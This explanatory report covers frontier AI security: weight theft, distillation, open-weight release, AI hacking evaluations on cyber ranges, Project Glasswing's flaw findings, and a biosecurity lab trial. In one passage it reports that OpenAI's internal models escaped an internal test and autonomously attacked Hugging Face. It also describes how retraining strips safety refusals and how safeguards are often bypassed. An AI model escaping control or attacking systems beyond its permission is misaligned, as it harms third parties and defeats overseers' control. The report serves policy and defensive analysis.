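# Cybersecurity and biosecurity gaps in frontier AI: protecting model weights and dangerous capabilities in the near term

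## Model weights, safeguards and the ways a dangerous capability can spread

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A model that summarizes contracts and fixes software can also help someone break into computer systems, and it may help with biological weapons, though experts dispute how much. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments issued a declaration that drew attention to risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. RAND, an American research nonprofit, cites that declaration at the start of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft.

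The word "cybersecurity" has two meanings in this subject, and people often switch between them. It can mean protecting the computers that hold an AI company's models from hackers, spies and dishonest employees. It can also mean the models' own hacking ability, which a customer or a thief could use against a hospital, a ministry or another AI company. A developer with excellent defenses may still sell access to a model that writes attack software.

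Biosecurity here concerns only what a model enables. The worry is that someone with a laboratory, or with plans for one, gets further with the model's help than without it. Server security is therefore also a biosecurity measure, because whoever steals a model also gets its knowledge of biology.

### What weights are, and why a copy is cheap

Inside a model, simple processing units pass signals to one another through layers of connections. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes a mistake. Together, these adjustments produce a model that can write, translate and program. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped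 to guide, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then train the model further on chosen material to make it better at particular jobs and teach it what to refuse. The whole process now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

All that spending produces a file, which is several terabytes for the biggest models. Anyone who has the file can skip the training. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Three words make about four tokens, so a text as long as a 100,000-word novel would cost less than a dollar. RAND also cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, which would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens at the same rate. The running price is dated, and newer models use more computing power because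 they work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Even at a hundred times the price, the novel-length text would cost about $67.

A thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, and chips to run the model. Neither is much of an obstacle. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer could memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway. Know-how about training methods leaks in similar ways. A later RAND study points out that companies can gather weights on a few secured servers, while this know-how is scattered across code, documents and conversations. But a rival who steals only the know-how still has to pay for a training run.

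### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of its weights. Classifiers are separate models that run alongside the main model on the company's servers and block requests or answers they flag as dangerous. Account checks, monitoring and bans depend on the company's staff and customer records.

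Someone who copies a model's weights gets its trained refusals, but the developer can't monitor their requests or close their account. The refusals don't last long either. Bengio and colleagues describe how people who can alter a model's weights undo its safety training by training it again on harmful examples. They expect stolen weights to carry much the same risks as openly published ones, except that a thief has no reputation, customers or lawyers to consider.

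Safeguards are imperfect even when all of them are running. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that the leading American companies use several layers of safeguards to detect and prevent misuse, "with mixed success", and that they must weigh prevention against easy access to their products. According to Bengio and colleagues, attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a high rate.

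Whether users ever hold the weights is the developer's choice. With a closed model, customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and never see the file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. (The press often calls these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves.)

Before either kind of release, companies use new models internally, for testing and for their own work, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. A thief could already copy the model file at this stage, and the model can do damage before any customer has heard of it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the clearest case so far. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected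 an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test.

### Four routes to a malicious user

Suppose a developer's testers discover that its newly finished model can find zero-days in the control software of water utilities and turn them into working attacks. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A criminal group that wanted this ability could get it in four ways.

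**Theft.** The group breaks into the company, or bribes someone who works there, and copies the file. It then has the model's full capability without any working safeguards. The only defense against this route is to secure the weights by keeping few copies, giving few people access, and having staff use the model through interfaces that don't let them read the file. RAND grades such security on five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the strongest states. The file's size helps the defender a little, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Once the file has been stolen, the developer can do nothing more, and the utilities can only repair their software before the attack comes.

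Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred, because a competent intelligence service would not announce one and the victim might never notice.

**Misuse of a served model.** The group opens an account and asks the model for help. Every safeguard can apply because each request passes through the company's machines, and the company can cut off the group if it recognizes it. This route also has the most evidence of actual use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion and biological misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic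 says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological case studies. After these cases, Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

Account checks can miss attackers who use stolen credentials. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a victim's access keys for an AI service and used one of them to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. A check on who opened the account would have found a legitimate customer. Anthropic also states that it found no misuse of its strongest models apart from one case of illicit copying. This is only partly reassuring, because a company can count only the misuse it detects.

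**Release of open weights.** The developer publishes the model, or another developer publishes one nearly as good, and the group downloads it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". The protections that matter come before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, test the model with its refusals removed, or decide not to publish. Our imaginary developer's own caution would delay the spread only for a limited time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests.

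Open weights also have defensive uses. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so its investigators turned to open-weight models. The same safeguards could block a water utility from looking for security flaws in its own software.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. A rival AI company might do this by sending a competitor's model a vast number of questions and training its own model on the answers. A criminal group is unlikely to bother. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Developers can make it harder by detecting the mass questioning, closing the accounts behind it and limiting what the answers reveal.

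In September 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in accusing Chinese AI companies of distilling U.S. models on an "industrial scale". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes millions of requests, which the companies allegedly spread over different accounts and platforms. A copy made this way can lack the original's refusals. The White House had warned of this in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), although it was referring to guardrails meant to keep outputs politically neutral. It is less certain how much of a specific hazardous ability the copy gains. If the developer's classifiers block every answer about attacking control software, the copy can't learn from those answers, but it may still pick up enough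 general programming skill to find flaws in that software by itself.

One route can also lead to another. If a rival distilled the model and published the result, the criminal group could get the model's dangerous capability without any access to the original developer's systems. For the same reason, a company gains little from excellent classifiers if its weights are easy to steal. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the company has published it.

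Some protections lie outside the AI companies and work no matter which route the ability took. For the water utilities, that means repairing the software quickly. If the imagined ability were biological, the four routes would be the same, and the outside protections would include synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check what customers order and who they are.

### What counts as feasible within a year

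Some of these protections need little more than a decision and a few months of work, while others need hardware that nobody yet sells. The one-year line between them comes from RAND's 2024 study, based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. RAND lists eight urgent measures for protecting weights in the study's summary and says that "most are feasible to achieve within about a year given prioritization". RAND (2024) lists seven of the eight in the May 30 press release announcing the study and says "all are feasible to achieve within a year", leaving out the condition about priority.

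The study gives good reason to prefer "most". Both lists include confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the key only to approved software. The summary describes it as more challenging than the other measures, and a later chapter calls it feasible in the near term but "not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND gave five years as an example of how long work on defenses that would stop the most capable states might take.

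From here on, a protection counts as feasible within a year if it can be in full use, beyond a trial on a single server, about twelve months after the decision to adopt it, with existing technology and buildings. This excludes anything that still needs research or a redesigned data center. Reducing the number of employees who can read the weights is feasible by this definition. A purpose-built device that would let a model answer customers while its weights stay locked inside was not, at least when RAND recommended developing one.

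The test does not cover a measure's cost, whether a company wants it, which attackers it would stop, or whether anyone has decided to adopt it. RAND's one-year period, counted from publication, ended in mid-2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitment about protecting their weights.

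## Hacking: what current models can do and how fast defenders can respond

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding it. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations. By December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that professionals had built to withstand attack.

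An intrusion starts when someone finds a flaw in a program and writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. The intruder then moves from machine to machine until they reach the data or controls they want. To close the flaw, the program's maker has to write a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Models now speed up the attacker's work at every stage. They also help with patches, but much of the delay in patching comes from people having to check reports, test updates and schedule downtime.

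### Finding flaws

Mozilla ran Mythos Preview on its Firefox 150 browser before release and found and fixed 271 flaws. That was over ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that many of the flaws Mythos Preview has found had been in the software for 10 to 15 years.

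Software makers' monthly batches of fixes have grown accordingly. Microsoft averaged around 100 fixes a month in 2025. It released more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), which credits AI tools with both finding the bugs and helping to fix them.

The developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which an AI tool found a security bug and a different researcher then found the same bug independently. An attacker with similar tools can do the same, so a flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed is more dangerous than it used to be. But each fix is also more useful, because it removes a flaw that attackers would probably have found.

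### From a flaw to a working exploit

Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real, up-to-date software and hardware. Each challenge sets a goal that Irregular can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw to make it reachable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category.

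Along the way, Astra found and exploited zero-days in a widely used database system and a common browser. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protective layers for the test, so the browser exploit would not have taken over an ordinary computer by itself.

OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can build exploits for publicly known flaws. Astra might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

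Evidence from real attacks is thinner. Google has confirmed that attackers used a zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to a brief mention in HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Hackaday reports that in November 2026 attackers exploited an OpenSSH flaw to install a backdoor that appeared to be written by AI. Yet CISA lists only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 as known to be under attack. That list can't include attacks nobody has noticed, but the gap is so wide that most of the newly discovered flaws have probably not been exploited so far.

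### Attacks on a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds small simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

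The Last Ones was an easy target in some important ways. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, helped review its security design. The network has three separate sections, protected internal traffic and automated defenses on its machines, and AISI planted no route through it. The models' only objective was to gain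 administrative control of the research section, and they received no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models had to do their own security research and build their own tools to gain that control.

| Range | Published | Model | Attempts that reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (undefended, 32 steps) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
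| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended, with industrial equipment) | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
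| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which almost any criminal could afford.

AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections, which didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now depend on.

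Above all, no security team was watching. A run of 15 or 42 hours would give a good team plenty of time to notice an intruder, and it isn't clear that the newest models are better at staying hidden. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, though Astra was ahead on everything else.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

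### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks, each of which tests a particular hacking skill. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take, using recorded times for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

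In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length of task by almost three and the faster rate by almost six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

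These estimates rest on few data points. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI timed experts on few of those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable, so the estimates understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the models.

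The trend doesn't depend on any one model, though. When AISI left out each model in turn, its pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. That study involved ten security professionals and used a success threshold of 50%. A doubling time of around five months seems a fair summary of the period before Mythos Preview.

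### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. The company may not release a model graded High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model graded Critical must have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

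On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, met this standard. It paused all internal uses of the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On September 1, Astra became the first model it graded Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI decided to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It warned that the extra safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, which could include work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

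OpenAI set the standard, chose the tests and graded the result. Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The two findings are hard to reconcile because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the two companies may have tested against different levels of protection. In AISI's later test on Zero Energy, models given only a broad objective invented techniques to reach it. This supports the second condition fairly well, although the models faced no human defenders. OpenAI's grade is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that Astra could break into a well-run bank.

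### Why attackers may gain first

An attacker needs only one flaw that one victim hasn't fixed, while defenders have to get a fix onto every machine, which takes several steps. First, someone checks that a reported flaw is real and hasn't already been reported. The program's maintainers then write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. Finally, thousands of organizations test the patch on their own systems and find a time to install it.

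Installing patches without testing them is risky. A Microsoft security update in April 2026 could make some servers restart repeatedly, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes, according to Help Net Security. A hospital can't tolerate many disruptions like that. But waiting has become risky too, because attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures the ability to build exploits for flaws that are already public.

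The software industry's customs for handling flaws date from a slower time. Anthropic explains that researchers normally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users can update first. Haigh now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours. In November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch the OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using.

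In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to every kind of software. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that he blamed the industry for putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products, which left old weaknesses that skilled people can exploit with AI tools. A month earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, had warned that defenders could no longer assume that hostile actors lag many months behind the frontier. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the directorate pointed to researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

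### Project Glasswing: many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation used the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In the open-source projects alone, Mythos Preview flagged 6,202. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90% as real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Fixes took about two weeks on average, and some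 maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public records of the security flaws it had found. Anthropic claimed 37,966 discoveries by then but listed only 7,349 of them individually. After excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn, 5,276 valid entries remained. Garrity found 217 marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4% of the valid entries and 0.6% of the claimed total. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked 15 as fixed.

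The true number of fixes is probably higher than the public list shows. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, so the list can't include everything that partners repaired in their own products. In September, VulnCheck also found that the list was updated only in occasional batches and that its entries didn't add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details, and he rejected the idea that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Even if maintainers had fixed several times as many flaws as the list shows, most of the valid ones would still be unfixed.

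One cause of the backlog is that many people are needed to check what the model finds. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all findings. This moves much of the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

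### The long-run case for defenders

A finished program contains a limited number of flaws, and its makers have the source code and can search for flaws before release and repair those they find. If they remove nearly everything that current models can detect, an attacker who later uses a similar model will find little. According to HotHardware, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days.

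The better results so far come from organizations that scanned systems they controlled and could repair. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws across government systems. AISI spent two weeks searching a test version of its own research platform and repaired several real faults. Customers of Claude Security, a service that scans a company's code and proposes patches, fixed 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. With Glasswing's open-source scans, Anthropic found the flaws but outside maintainers had to deal with them, and the fixes stalled. Paying more people to check reports and write patches might therefore help more than improving the model further.

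The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run has two weak points. Programs keep changing, and each update can bring new flaws. Stronger models also find flaws that weaker ones missed. Mythos Preview found ten times more in Firefox than its predecessor did, so a company that has cleaned its code with one model may have to start again with the next. The long-run advantage is most plausible for a browser or a phone, whose maker can search the code continually and send updates to every user, and much less plausible for a factory controller that hasn't been updated since its manufacturer closed.

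### What defenders can do within a year

Early access to capable models meets the one-year test because companies already provide it. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and expanded Daybreak, its access program for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that ordinary frontier models had been refusing many defenders' requests. But this head start helps only if defenders use it to get fixes installed, and Haigh's forecast for open models suggests they may have a year or less to do so.

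Software makers can also publish patches more often. Oracle has moved its main security updates from a quarterly to a monthly schedule, and the OpenSSH team has promised more frequent releases so that fixes don't wait for the next batch. Users can install patches faster too. The NCSC recommends automatic updates and, where a supplier offers it, hot patching, which changes a program without interrupting it.

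Defenders cannot fix every flaw at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. The NCSC advises organizations to begin with systems that face the internet, and Hackaday suggests starting with the roughly 200 flaws on CISA's list. NIST, the American standards agency that adds detail to the public catalog of flaws, has already had to prioritize. After processing over 42,000 entries in 2025, it decided to concentrate on flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws in software that is critical or used by the federal government.

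Other measures help even when a flaw has no patch. Organizations can disconnect services that don't need the internet, replace passwords with passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to a break-in. Continuous monitoring deserves special attention because the models AISI tested have not yet faced a real security team. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new. Many organizations have had years to follow it, and most could do so within a year using existing tools.

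### Old systems and new encryption

Some systems can't receive patches because their makers no longer support them. The NCSC wants organizations to replace these systems or take them offline, and to assume in the meantime that any exposed to the internet may already be compromised. Disconnecting an old server can take an afternoon, but replacing the machinery it runs may take several budget cycles, especially where a hospital or utility can't stop work during the change. Whitehouse also urged software makers to adopt memory safety, which prevents a large class of programming errors. For old programs, this often means rewriting code that works, which is slow and expensive.

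Encryption may need a similar overhaul. It scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Experts have long expected quantum computers, which are still in development, to solve some of these problems. Post-quantum encryption uses problems that should be too hard for both kinds of computer.

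On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies had increased the threat to encryption, and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to its recommended encryption standards. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. The government has not identified the companies or the weaknesses. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical way to use quantum computers even against post-quantum encryption, but a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery.

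Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, called the NSA's warning "not business as usual". The NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also issued a calmer joint statement, which said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption systems. The warning and the statement are compatible, because an upgrade can be urgent long before anyone can break the old system. Spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption can't protect files they have already copied. But outsiders can't judge how much closer anyone is to breaking the old encryption without knowing what the AI companies found.

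How long the upgrade takes depends on who has to do it. Users of ordinary browsers and phones can leave it to the supplier. HeadTopics' *NSA Warning*, an aggregator's report, quotes Whitehouse's figure that 70% of British internet traffic is already protected against the new discoveries. Large organizations with custom-built systems must find every place where they use the old methods and may have to replace equipment. The NSA told agencies to isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade immediately, and they can take those two steps well within a year. The full upgrade will take longer, and the AI companies' unpublished discoveries will need protection in the meantime. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that hackers could steal any code-breaking method an AI company finds.

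## Biological weapons: what models add and which barriers stand outside them

A model can carry out an entire cyberattack on a computer, whereas someone has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory and then release it. These physical steps put more barriers in an attacker's way, but they also make the danger harder to measure. AISI can test a model on a simulated company network and count the steps it completes, while nobody can run the same test with a real weapon.

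### From intent to harm

An attacker must first know what could cause harm and why, then plan for money, premises, helpers and secrecy. The attacker must then obtain materials and equipment, have the laboratory skill to make a working weapon from them, and find a way to release it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway".

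Models can help most with knowledge and planning, which consist of reading, reasoning and writing. They can also advise on what to buy, although a supplier still has to agree to sell it. They can explain a laboratory technique or suggest why an attempt failed, but experts disagree about how much practice this advice can replace. Release requires more planning, and then action in places where other people may notice. Guerra adds that a model might affect whether someone wants to cause harm, which is even harder to test.

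An attack fails if any one stage fails, so a model that removes one barrier adds danger only if the attacker can get past the others. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode", and calling for a law that would make DNA manufacturers screen their orders. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter, including this warning, to the White House. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies among the other signatories.

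### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory skill comes from Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organizers randomly divided the participants into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group of 76 could search the internet, with every known AI tool blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

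Five tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without a teacher. They had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main measure of success, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks.

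| Completion of the three central tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the organizers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and practiced forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but almost everyone failed with or without them, and nine successes are too few to show much about what helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how rarely the internet group succeeded, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

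Participants with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that met the standard. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

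After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have had no effect or reduced success by about a quarter. They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%. Participants with models also got further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organizers tracked.

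Active Site removed obstacles that a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and keeping them separate. But a real attacker could study at home, ask other people for help and keep trying after eight weeks, which the participants couldn't do. The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

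### Why written tests look more alarming

Teran writes in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security* that models now outperform human virologists in answering expert-level questions. Developers' own trials have also found larger effects than Active Site did. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

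A plan can score well without anyone trying to carry it out, and test questions come from experts who already know what to ask. The novices at Active Site often didn't know what to ask, and they couldn't always tell when an answer was wrong. Some of what they needed was easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

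*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a lack of hands-on skill was what held the novices back. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and looked at one step that required no laboratory work, choosing the right materials for a task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

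This makes a large difference to the success rate at the bench. If 56 people made the right choices, about 21% of them succeeded. If only 29 did, the figure is 41%. The higher figure may overstate novices' ability, since the people who chose well could have been the most able to begin with. Even so, part of the failure came from the models' bad advice, which developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to show more uplift.

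Other SecureBio scientists go further. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is an unreliable barrier. The trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a task the organizers had expected to be hard. But it also counts against their argument, because about 94% of all participants failed to complete the central sequence, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory.

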